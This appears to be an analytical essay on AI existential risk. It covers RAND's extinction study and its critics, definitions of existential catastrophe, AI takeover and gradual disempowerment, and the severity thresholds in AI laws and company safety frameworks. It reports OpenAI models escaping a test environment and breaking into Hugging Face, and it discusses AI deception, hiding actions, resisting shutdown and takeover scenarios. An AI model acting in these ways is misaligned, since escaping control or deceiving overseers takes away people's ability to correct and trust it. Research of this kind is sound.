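The Dutch example supports this better than the Observatory makes clear. During the occupation, the Nazis murdered about 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, roughly three-quarters of the country's Jewish population. That was nearly 90 times the number of people killed in the bombing. They could do this because they already controlled the police, the railways and the population registers.

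But the Dutch had other reasons to surrender besides the bombing. German troops had already overrun much of the country, and the Dutch could expect most of their people to live if they gave in. People who expected surrender to kill everyone would have much less reason to stop fighting. The occupation also ended after five years because foreign armies defeated Germany, and no outside army could rescue the whole world. Whether such a loss of control would be existential even if nobody died is a separate question.

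The Observatory's second objection is that a mind much more capable than ours would not have to use any of RAND's three methods. The Observatory describes the team as trying to look inside a superintelligence and predict what it would do. It also notes that the full study is less reassuring than Vermeer's article. For example, the team considered two of the three routes to nuclear war, deception and unauthorised control, to be serious risks. Its only reason for not calling them existential was that a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

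### Threats with no stated mechanism

Readers of the Observatory's reply objected that it never described a method that would work. One wrote that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the obvious first step was to offer a counterexample. Another complaint was that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone.

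This is a serious weakness, because if every method that researchers reject can be replaced by an unknown one, no analysis could ever lower anybody's estimate of the danger. The three nuclear mechanisms scientists proposed before 1983 could at least be disproved, because each depended on claims about nitrogen, fallout or ozone that other people could check.

People who share the Observatory's view also have trouble being specific. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News. The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade told ABC News that such arguments were "sci-fi" and helped AI companies recruit staff. The arguments might help with recruiting, but that would not make them false.

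A common defence is an analogy with chess. A beginner can safely predict that a grandmaster will win without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. The prediction is safe because grandmasters have beaten beginners many times, under rules that both sides must follow. An AI has never fought humanity, and the physical world limits both of them in ways that a chessboard does not. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* relies on those limits when it calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. But humans have driven many species to extinction by means that no animal could have foreseen, so people's failure to imagine how an AI could kill them is poor evidence that they are safe.

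The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors ask how humanity would survive AI, because stories about how AI would destroy humanity are easy to dismiss as speculation. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think at least one premise is false. The first could be false because a technical barrier will stop AI from becoming so powerful, or because governments will ban the research. Even if AI does become that powerful, the systems might have goals that leave people unharmed, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

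Suppose that all four protections must fail before humanity dies. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing when the others have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. The figures are still guesses, but the method gives both sides something to investigate, such as whether a ban exists or how often monitoring catches an AI that misbehaves.

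Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people would give up large benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". That is a judgement about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, which the three scenarios don't settle. The Observatory wants RAND to redo the analysis.

### Soot and adversaries

Some writers prefer to compare AI with nuclear winter instead of nuclear explosions. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* argues that likening AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. The comparison with nuclear winter works well for harms that build up slowly and indirectly, but badly for an AI that is trying to kill people, because such an AI, unlike soot, could pursue survivors.

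Imagine 1,000 isolated refuges, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing in the first year. In a nuclear winter, that chance falls as the soot comes down, here with an e-folding time of 8.7 years. Against an adversary that keeps searching, it stays at 5 per cent every year:

| Years | Refuges left in a nuclear winter | Refuges left against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 726 | 599 |
| 50 | 628 | 77 |
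| 100 | 627 | 6 |
| 200 | 627 | Probably none |

The two threats look similar for the first decade. After that, the refuges in the nuclear winter are nearly safe, while there is only about a 3 per cent chance that even one of those facing the other threat lasts 200 years. The 5 per cent figure used in the table is invented, and real refuges would not fail independently. But the table shows why the islands and remote valleys that make nuclear extinction unlikely are less reassuring against an enemy that can search for them.

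An adversary could also combine methods. The RAND team acknowledged that an adversary might use nuclear weapons against people who had survived a pandemic. A weapon that could never kill eight billion scattered people might be enough to kill the last few groups, so ruling out each method separately does not rule out a combination.

Humanity's past is less useful as evidence here too, because the eruptions, ice ages and diseases our ancestors survived could not study their defences and change plans, as an AI might. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reported an earlier RAND discussion in which Nidhi Kalra pointed to our species' resilience over millions of years. Two of the other panellists thought AI did threaten humanity's future.

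In other respects an adversary is easier to deal with than soot. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe that ended humanity would have to defeat people's efforts to respond. People might detect a hostile AI, cut off its power, destroy its computers or bargain with it. It might also have reasons to keep them alive. And it would need electricity and spare parts to keep working for the whole 200 years in the table, while soot needs neither.

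The two threats also differ in what researchers can calculate. Those who disagree about nuclear winter mostly agree on the chain from warheads to fires, soot, cooling and hunger, and can say which link they dispute. Researchers have not agreed on such a chain for AI. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, June 2026) proposed measuring the risk with three indicators borrowed from models of populations and ecosystems. Moon co-wrote both this paper and the extinction study. The indicators may prove useful, but researchers are still choosing what to measure and are a long way from an equivalent of the teragrams of soot used in nuclear winter research.

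### What had changed by late 2026

Autonomy has changed the most since May 2025. Vermeer had described developers as trying to build more autonomous AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. In *How AI Could Kill Us All*, Klare (2026) recounts that the models started many agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. He adds that OpenAI had been using the models for complex cyberattacks to expose weaknesses in highly secure systems.

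Unauthorised action by AI agents is therefore no longer hypothetical. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would aim to kill people. Klare takes it as evidence that AI will pursue its own interests, but the models were carrying out cyberattacks because OpenAI had set them to do so. Going beyond the limits of the test does not show that they had aims of their own.

The agents also did not need to operate for years. That January, experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought AI was still unreliable over long tasks, though even brief autonomy could speed up cyberattacks. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published after the break-in, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. By its account, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding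 their actions and resisting shutdown.

AI had already partly met the requirement to deceive people when RAND published its study. Vermeer himself wrote in 2025 that developers had seen AI with a capacity for scheming and deception. An AI might not need to be especially persuasive, since the Existential Risk Observatory suggests it could steal money and hire people without telling them what the work was for. Keeping a large project secret is harder. The Hugging Face break-in became public within the month, whereas a geoengineering plot would have to stay secret for as long as it took to make hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas.

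Robots are the other way for an AI to act in the physical world. Under the extinction study's assumptions, an AI without human help would need "generally capable robotics". Four months later, Vermeer and Lathrop, with other colleagues, addressed that prospect in a separate paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025). They considered it plausible that someone could soon build a generally capable robot run by human-level AI, and warned that a single software update might make millions of robots serve an adversary.

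That is a forecast, and the authors say many technical problems remain. The attacks they describe would also fall far short of causing extinction. In their most detailed example, hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, putting about a million people at direct risk. RAND has since studied a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems, but the scenario is not evidence that AI can do this.

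The requirement that recent events have changed least is that an AI be able to maintain itself without humans. An AI that outlived humanity would have to mine fuel, run power stations, and replace worn-out chips and machines, using robots that could also repair one another. Breaking into a computer network requires none of this. But an AI that had taken control could keep some people alive to do the work until robots could replace them, so its dependence on humans might delay extinction without preventing it.

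## Is losing control to AI an existential catastrophe if people survive?

People could lose control of their future to AI and go on living, perhaps comfortably, for thousands of years. RAND's team left that outcome out of its study of AI and extinction because it counted only the death of every human being. Under Ord's definition, losing control is an existential catastrophe if the loss is permanent and destroys most of the future's potential value. The answer therefore depends on whether people could ever regain control and how much a future directed by AI would be worth, and researchers disagree about both.

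### Four ways to define the loss

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares four kinds of definition of existential catastrophe: extinction, loss of the value the future would actually have had, loss of the future's expected value, and loss of humanity's potential. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Even extinction, seemingly the simplest test, needs adjusting. Only premature extinction can count, as in Bostrom's later definition. Greaves also thinks it need not matter which species survives. If machines replaced humans, that might not be a disaster if the machines were intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences). Even machines that felt nothing might do no great harm overall if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives. She arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent,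 sentient life", which still leaves out a permanent worldwide tyranny.

A definition based on the value actually lost would count the tyranny as an existential catastrophe only if it lasted, which nobody living under it could know for certain. Helping a stranger across the road could also count as one, because it slightly changes who meets whom and which children people have, and a century later someone born as a result might found a permanent dictatorship. Greaves finds this implication "arguably a little strange" but harmless, since nobody could have predicted the dictatorship and refusing to help might equally have led to one.

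Expected value avoids the problem, because on the evidence available at the time, helping the stranger makes a dictatorship no more likely.

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by the loss of potential. If potential means the best future that is still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling has destroyed none of it, because the best future could still happen. Greaves thinks such a regime should obviously count as an existential catastrophe. She also rejects measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity did everything right, since people fear many of these disasters because humanity would not do everything right. She thinks the most sensible meaning of "potential" is expected value.

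### How large must the loss be?

On the definition that Greaves prefers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes a large fraction of the future's expected value. To say what a large fraction is, she compares the event with immediate, painless extinction. The event counts if it removes more than a fraction α of the expected value that immediate extinction would remove. In simplified notation:

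*E* − *E*(*C*) > α × (*E* − *E*(*X*))

Here *E* is the expected value of the future as things stand, *E*(*C*) is its expected value if the event happens, and *E*(*X*) is its expected value if humanity immediately dies out. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but says 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She does not try to settle on an exact value, because the everyday idea of an existential catastrophe is just as vague.

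Suppose that extinction is worth 0 and today's expected future is worth 100. An event then has to remove more than 50 or more than 90, depending on α. These are three invented cases, in which a permanent collapse, takeover or dictatorship leaves a future worth 0:

| Event | Expected value afterwards | Loss | Counts if α is 50%? | Counts if α is 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war with a 15% chance of unrecoverable collapse and full recovery otherwise | 85 | 15 | No | No |
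| An AI takeover with a 70% chance of a permanently worthless future and no loss otherwise | 30 | 70 | Yes | No |
| A world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown and no loss if it is | 1 | 99 | Yes | Yes |

The war in the first row might kill billions of people, while the takeover in the second might kill nobody. The war is an existential risk because it has a 15 per cent chance of leading to a collapse that would count as an existential catastrophe at either value of α. But the war itself is not an existential catastrophe, so people who recovered from it would have avoided one.

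Some futures might be worse than extinction. If the future had an expected value of 100, a takeover with a 30 per cent chance of leading to permanent mass suffering worth −100, and no loss otherwise, would reduce that value to 40. With the threshold set at a 50 per cent loss of expected value, the takeover would count as an existential catastrophe, although it would probably do no lasting harm.

The condition of permanence excludes a case Greaves imagines, in which a sadist creates an enormous number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh everything good in the rest of history, so the loss of expected value could be as large as in an extinction. She sees some reason to exclude this case from the definition, because the dangers people actually worry about would damage the whole future.

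An event can be an existential catastrophe under this definition even if people later recover everything. Suppose that α is 50 per cent and that humans overthrow the AI in the table's second row. The takeover was still an existential catastrophe. The overthrow raises the expected value from 30 back to 100, an equally large gain that Ord and his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt call an "existential eucatastrophe". Most people would find it more natural to say that the catastrophe had not been existential after all. With Greaves's definition, though, people can classify an event when it happens, without waiting to see what follows.

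### When people find out

In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world. Life becomes grim, but people organise a resistance and expect to win. Only the dictators' inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime impossible to overthrow. Greaves asks what we should say if everyone else found out.

Suppose people thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the regime was permanent, and then discovered that it was. The expected value of the future, given their evidence, would fall from 80 to 0. If an existential catastrophe is any event that lowers expected value this much when people learn of it, the discovery is one. Yet the discovery did no damage, because the regime was already permanent.

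Greaves therefore considers only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. Her method is called counterfactual imaging, and the one she rejects is called conditioning. Finding out about the lock-in does not make the regime harder to overthrow, so the discovery itself causes no loss. She doubts that counting the discovery as a catastrophe would lead to bad decisions, because people cannot avoid bad news about the regime without also giving up the chance of good news. But she prefers to say that evidence of a catastrophe is not itself the catastrophe. Similarly, if engineers found that an AI had put itself beyond anyone's control a year earlier, the catastrophe would have happened a year earlier.

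Showing that the takeover was the catastrophe is harder. Suppose the event is described as "a dictatorship takes over the world", and the evidence supports only a 20 per cent chance that it will last for ever. The event then removes 20 and does not count. It removes 100 if it is described as "a dictatorship takes over the world and nobody can ever remove it". The definition gives the intended answer only for the second description, and nobody outside the inner circle could have known that description was true.

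Greaves considers using objective chances instead of probabilities based on anyone's evidence. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even, and he seems to have meant a fact about the situation. Likewise, the regime's chance of lasting was close to 100 per cent whether or not anyone knew it. Greaves leans against this option because a chance depends on how detailed the description of the world is, and it is unclear how detailed it should be. For AI, the choice between chances and evidence could matter for years, since people might not know whether they could still regain control.

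### After a takeover

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, drew a distinction in 2023 between dying and "having a bad future". By an AI takeover, he meant that AI systems govern the world and neither share human values nor care much about helping people. These were his estimates:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
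| Most people die because of a takeover (part of the 20%) | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years | 46% |

The 46 per cent is made up of all 22 points for takeover, 9 for extinction from other causes, such as a more destructive kind of war, and 15 for other permanent mistakes, such as a dystopia that humans create themselves. Subtracting the 20 per cent in which most people die leaves 26 points, so most people would still be alive ten years later in more than half of the futures that Christiano considered ruined. He described the figures as guesses that changed from day to day and advised against deferring to them.

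Christiano counted every takeover as irreversible damage because humanity would have given up control over its destiny. He expected this to be bad on average, although he said a takeover might not lead to "an objectively terrible future". Another forecaster who replied to him thought many people would live fairly reasonable lives in about half of takeovers.

Greenblatt, who estimates in notes for Redwood Research that the chance of extinction after a takeover is about 25 per cent, explains why an AI with total power might let people live. An AI that did not care about humans at all would probably kill them as a side effect of its growing industry, for instance by boiling the oceans. But keeping them alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for human survival could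 be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is roughly a 70 per cent chance that such a preference would exist and be sufficient.

A reader of the notes put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Training an AI to value human life would take a lot of skill, and developers with that much skill would probably have prevented the takeover. Greenblatt's estimate also rests on the possibility that the AI would trade with alien civilisations that want humans to survive, which is even harder to assess.

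An AI that only slightly preferred human survival might still boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Another of Greenblatt's critics expected that either very few people would die or nearly everyone would, and grouped extinction with a tiny number of survivors living in zoo-like conditions. That grouping makes sense for anyone interested in the value of the future.

Greenblatt's 25 per cent can go into Greaves's inequality. The other 75 per cent of takeovers leave survivors, and the result depends on how much their future is worth:

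| Worth of the future if people survive | Loss from the takeover | Counts if α is 50%? | Counts if α is 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 92.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 70 | Yes | No |
| 80 | 40 | No | No |

The takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold if the survivors' future is worth less than about 67, and at the 90 per cent threshold if it is worth less than about 13. The table gives no separate weight to deaths in takeovers that humanity survives, which Greenblatt estimates at about 35 per cent of the population. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would add a large loss for these deaths.

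Someone who thinks most of the future's value lies in what humans might build across the galaxy would choose a figure near 0, because the survivors might control only a billionth of the resources. Someone who wants people on Earth to be safe and happy might choose 80 if the AI treated them well. The lives of the AI systems, or of beings they create, could also be worth so much that the future would be nearly as valuable as before, even if humans had no say in it.

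Greenblatt thinks it should make little difference to what people do now whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 or 90 per cent. That follows if survivors would have almost nothing of value. On a scale where a future without a takeover is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, if a future with survivors is worth 5, raising the chance of extinction from 10 to 90 per cent increases the expected loss only from 95.5 to 99.5. If that future is worth 80, the expected loss rises from 28 to 92. Greenblatt does expect a takeover to make the future much less good, but people who don't expect this have good reason to care which figure is right.

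### Gradual disempowerment

AI systems might also end up in charge without seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. If AI could do all this work, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want.

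Humans could lose control without anyone intending it. A company that insisted on having humans check every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. The nearest existing example is a state that lives on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore its citizens' wishes because it doesn't need their taxes.

The obvious remedies could make people more dependent. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People would then rely on the government for everything, while the government would get its money from AI and no longer rely on them. Kulveit and colleagues know of no "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

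"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two kinds of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In the relative kind, people might be richer than they are today, living on investments or state payments, while AI makes more and more of the decisions. Elections might continue without affecting much, and eventually nearly all economic activity could serve purposes that have nothing to do with humans. In the absolute kind, people could no longer afford food, land or energy because AI systems could make more profitable use of those resources, and humanity could go extinct as a result.

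Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, whether or not anyone's quality of life falls. This is the hardest case for any severity threshold, because nobody has to die and measured living standards might steadily improve. A threshold based only on deaths would not count it as a catastrophe.

Gradual loss of control also has no obvious event to classify. Ord says he uses "catastrophe" in the usual sense of "a single decisive event", but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the combined result of many AI systems, with no single defining event.

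Suppose that each year's changes remove 5 per cent of the remaining expected value. After 14 years less than half of the original value is left, and after 45 years less than a tenth. Yet no single year's changes come near α. Someone who checked every new law, product and company merger against the inequality would never find an existential catastrophe.

One solution is to treat the whole process as a single event, as historians do with a war made up of thousands of battles. The version of Greaves's definition that uses objective chances also helps, because it compares the expected value at two dates. If α is 50 per cent, an existential catastrophe occurs between year 0 and year 14. But by the same calculation one also occurs between year 1 and year 15, so the definition can establish that a catastrophe happened without giving it a date. Ord would date a slow disaster to the point of no return,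 but a steady decline may not have one if regaining control gets a little harder every year.

### Many small harms and a trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have withstood causes it to collapse permanently.

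Her example is set in 2040. Faked images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power and communication networks, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and countries that no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

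Unlike gradual disempowerment, this scenario contains an event that could count under the inequality, but it is the cyberattack rather than the harms that weakened society beforehand. Suppose the accumulated harms lower the expected value of the future from 100 to 60, and the cyberattack lowers it from 60 to 5. The harms remove 40 per cent, which is too little to count. The attack removes 55 of the remaining 60, or 92 per cent, which counts at either value of α. The same attack might have caused only a brief disruption in a healthier society, so an analyst who looked only for events above the threshold would study cyberattacks and overlook the conditions that made this one so destructive.

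Kasirzadeh similarly complains that researchers and regulators usually treat surveillance, job losses and false information as social problems, separate from existential risk. If such harms can add up to a collapse, this separation hides part of the danger. Her scenario shows how such a collapse could happen but not how likely it is, and she calls for computer simulations to test the idea.

### Could people take control back?

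Both gradual scenarios depend on the damage being permanent, and this is their weakest point. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread worldwide, but not why it would last. Most of the disrupted economies were growing again within two years.

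Kulveit and colleagues have a better argument that the loss of control could be permanent. Cruel or incompetent regimes of the past eventually fell, partly because they still depended on the people they mistreated. Workers could strike, soldiers could change sides, and a state that let its people starve grew weaker. A state run by AI might have none of these weaknesses, and might be able to predict a protest and stop it before it began.

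Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that both scenarios show a society sliding into disaster with hardly any opposition. People who expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom will organise, vote, strike and perhaps fight, and may do so long before AI is powerful enough to resist them. The slide could stop, reverse, or go differently in different countries. Jedlička accuses both papers of including only the feedback that makes matters worse.

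The charge is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and stop the process, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. But neither explains in much detail why organised resistance would fail early on, while governments and companies still needed people. Jedlička does not show that it would succeed either. Open conflict over AI might be a disaster in itself, and his list of social forces includes some that make changes harder to undo.

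The disagreement can decide how we classify the outcome. Suppose again that permanent disempowerment is worth 0 and that people who regain control lose nothing. If they have a 30 per cent chance of regaining it, the expected loss is 70, which counts as an existential catastrophe when α is 50 per cent. If resistance raises their chance to 60 per cent, the expected loss is 40 and no longer counts. Greaves's definition requires only a probability of permanence, which is an advantage because nobody could be certain. But two people with the same values and the same α can still classify the outcome differently if they disagree about that probability, and there is no record of lost control over AI to help them agree.

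### Whose idea of a good future?

Cremer and Kemp object to the whole approach in *Democratising Risk* (2021), which they wrote while working at the two best-known university centres for existential risk, in Oxford and Cambridge. They argue that the field's main definitions mix the study of disasters with one particular idea of what humanity should become. Under Bostrom's 2013 account, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it died in a nuclear war next year, but also if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put these two futures in the same category.

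Cremer and Kemp also find Ord's approach circular. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then take a long time to reflect on what its potential is, but people cannot tell which dangers threaten their potential until they have some idea of what it is. Cremer and Kemp also ask how severe a loss has to be, and how likely to be permanent, before it is existential. Without answers, they say, two analysts with different assumptions could classify the same danger differently and have no method for settling the disagreement.

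The complaint also has a political side. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp point out that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Measures meant to prevent an existential catastrophe could then help bring about a permanent tyranny, which Ord would also call one. Cremer and Kemp want far more people to have a say in which of these risks are worth taking.

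They propose studying four subjects separately: the causes of global catastrophes, the causes of extinction, the ethics of extinction, and the ethics of different kinds of society. Scientists could then study the first two without agreeing on what makes a good future. This would prevent some confusion. Journalists, for example, have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

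Greaves discusses a related suggestion from Ord and Cotton-Barratt, who saw some advantages in a definition free of value judgements. She would keep the value judgement in the definition and use it to choose which possible events deserve attention. Researchers could then study those events, such as a lock-in through AI, in neutral terms. In practice this is close to what Cremer and Kemp want, since under either approach a scientist could estimate how likely people are to lose control without deciding how bad that would be.

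Greaves also doubts that neutral definitions would remove the disagreement. People who agreed on which events belonged in a category would still argue about how bad those events were. They would argue even about extinction, since some philosophers think that the early end of humanity would not be very bad, or would even be good because of how humans treat other animals. Calling extinction the worst outcome requires a value judgement, even though the term can be defined without one.

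Her inequality partly answers Cremer and Kemp's question about severity and permanence by showing how more of one can offset less of the other. A 60 per cent chance of permanently losing everything is equivalent to a certainty of permanently losing 60 per cent. People still have to choose α and decide what the future is worth, but they can state these choices and see how much depends on them.

The separation that Cremer and Kemp propose could lead risk analysts to overlook a permanent but comfortable loss of control. Such a loss kills nobody, so it would be missing from studies of extinction and from any study of catastrophes that counts deaths. It would appear only in studies of the ethics of different societies, where few risk analysts would look for it. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with a list of dystopias that nearly every moral theory would condemn. That list would surely include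 a world in which people could not afford food because AI had a more profitable use for the land. But it might leave out a world in which people lived long, pleasant lives and decided nothing important, because moral theories differ over how much self-government matters.

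## What severity thresholds do AI laws and company safety rules use?

California's law on advanced AI treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The usual figure for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths, about 200,000 times higher. New York has adopted California's definition, and the European Union's definition has no numbers. None of the three laws has a separate category for extinction. AI companies have mentioned thousands of deaths or given no figure, but in practice they act on what a model can do, before it has hurt anyone.

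### California and New York

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. Under the text, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" has to meet four conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
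- A single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

Summaries of the law tend to leave out part of this. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists evading control alongside the casualty figure, as if either would be enough, but the risk of a model escaping its developer's control and doing little damage would not count. A comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the threshold as "50+ deaths", but 51 serious injuries would be enough even if nobody died.

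The single-incident condition makes it easier to say what caused the harm, but it excludes harm that builds up over time. If a model helped cause 100 separate incidents with ten deaths each, it would have contributed to 1,000 deaths without meeting the threshold. The accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes would count only once they led to an incident like the cyberattack on the power grids in her scenario, and gradual disempowerment might never count.

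Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists three exclusions from the state's definition of catastrophic risk: risks from publicly accessible information, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The second exclusion matters for nuclear war because one route RAND's team considered was a government giving AI a role in launch decisions. If the US government did that lawfully, the risk would fall outside California's definition however many people it threatened.

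New York first set a higher threshold than California. Its RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covered "critical harm" to at least 100 people or $1 billion of damage. It also had a stricter test of causation, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. An amendment replaced these provisions with California's wording, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states now share one definition of catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

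A threshold given in both casualties and dollars implies an exchange rate between them. Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold equated one death with $1 million. California's equates one death or serious injury with $20 million, and New York's original threshold equated it with $10 million. These rates probably mean very little, since they come from dividing one round number by another.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk and to send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. The Act does not require a company to stop when it crosses the threshold, so a company that followed its published framework could legally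 release a model it considered quite dangerous.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can result from how many people use the models or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from one incident. A slow loss of human influence could therefore fit the EU's definition much more easily than California's.

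Companies can show they comply with the Act by signing the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires them always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, they must judge how likely and how severe the harm is and whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must add safeguards and reassess the risk until it is.

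This duty is stronger than California's, but companies propose their own criteria for what counts as "acceptable". The Code does limit their choice of methods, and will often require state-of-the-art ones "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler ones. In its study of extinction, RAND placed the burden of proof on the opposite side by asking whether AI was "conclusively" a threat.

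The EU's rules also apply at a lower level of computing power than California's. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) puts the cut-off for systemic-risk models at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. Computing power determines which companies have duties, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous their models are.

### Outcome thresholds and capability thresholds

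California's 50-casualty threshold is an outcome threshold, set by how bad the harm is. A capability threshold is set by what a model can do. A company can test for that before anyone is harmed, for example by checking whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in the policies of 12 companies. METR, which evaluates AI models, describes these thresholds as points where a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A company therefore starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, identifies the capability that would make it much more likely, and tests for that capability.

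Each step after the first is a forecast. Suppose a model could help someone cause an epidemic, there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone will try to use it that way, and safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts. The annual chance of a successful attempt is then 1 in 1,000. The company can test whether the model has this ability, but it must use other evidence to estimate the chance of an attempt, the share of attempts that safeguards stop, and the number of people an epidemic would kill.

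OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) contains both kinds of threshold. It counts a harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the casualty threshold is about 40 times California's, but still only about one four-millionth of the world's population.

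The framework sets two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards. Because the levels depend on what a model could do, the framework can require safeguards before any severe harm occurs.

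The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) defined these as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". The definition does not specify a number of deaths. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that each level has its own approach to mitigation, but criticises the company for still relying on its internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

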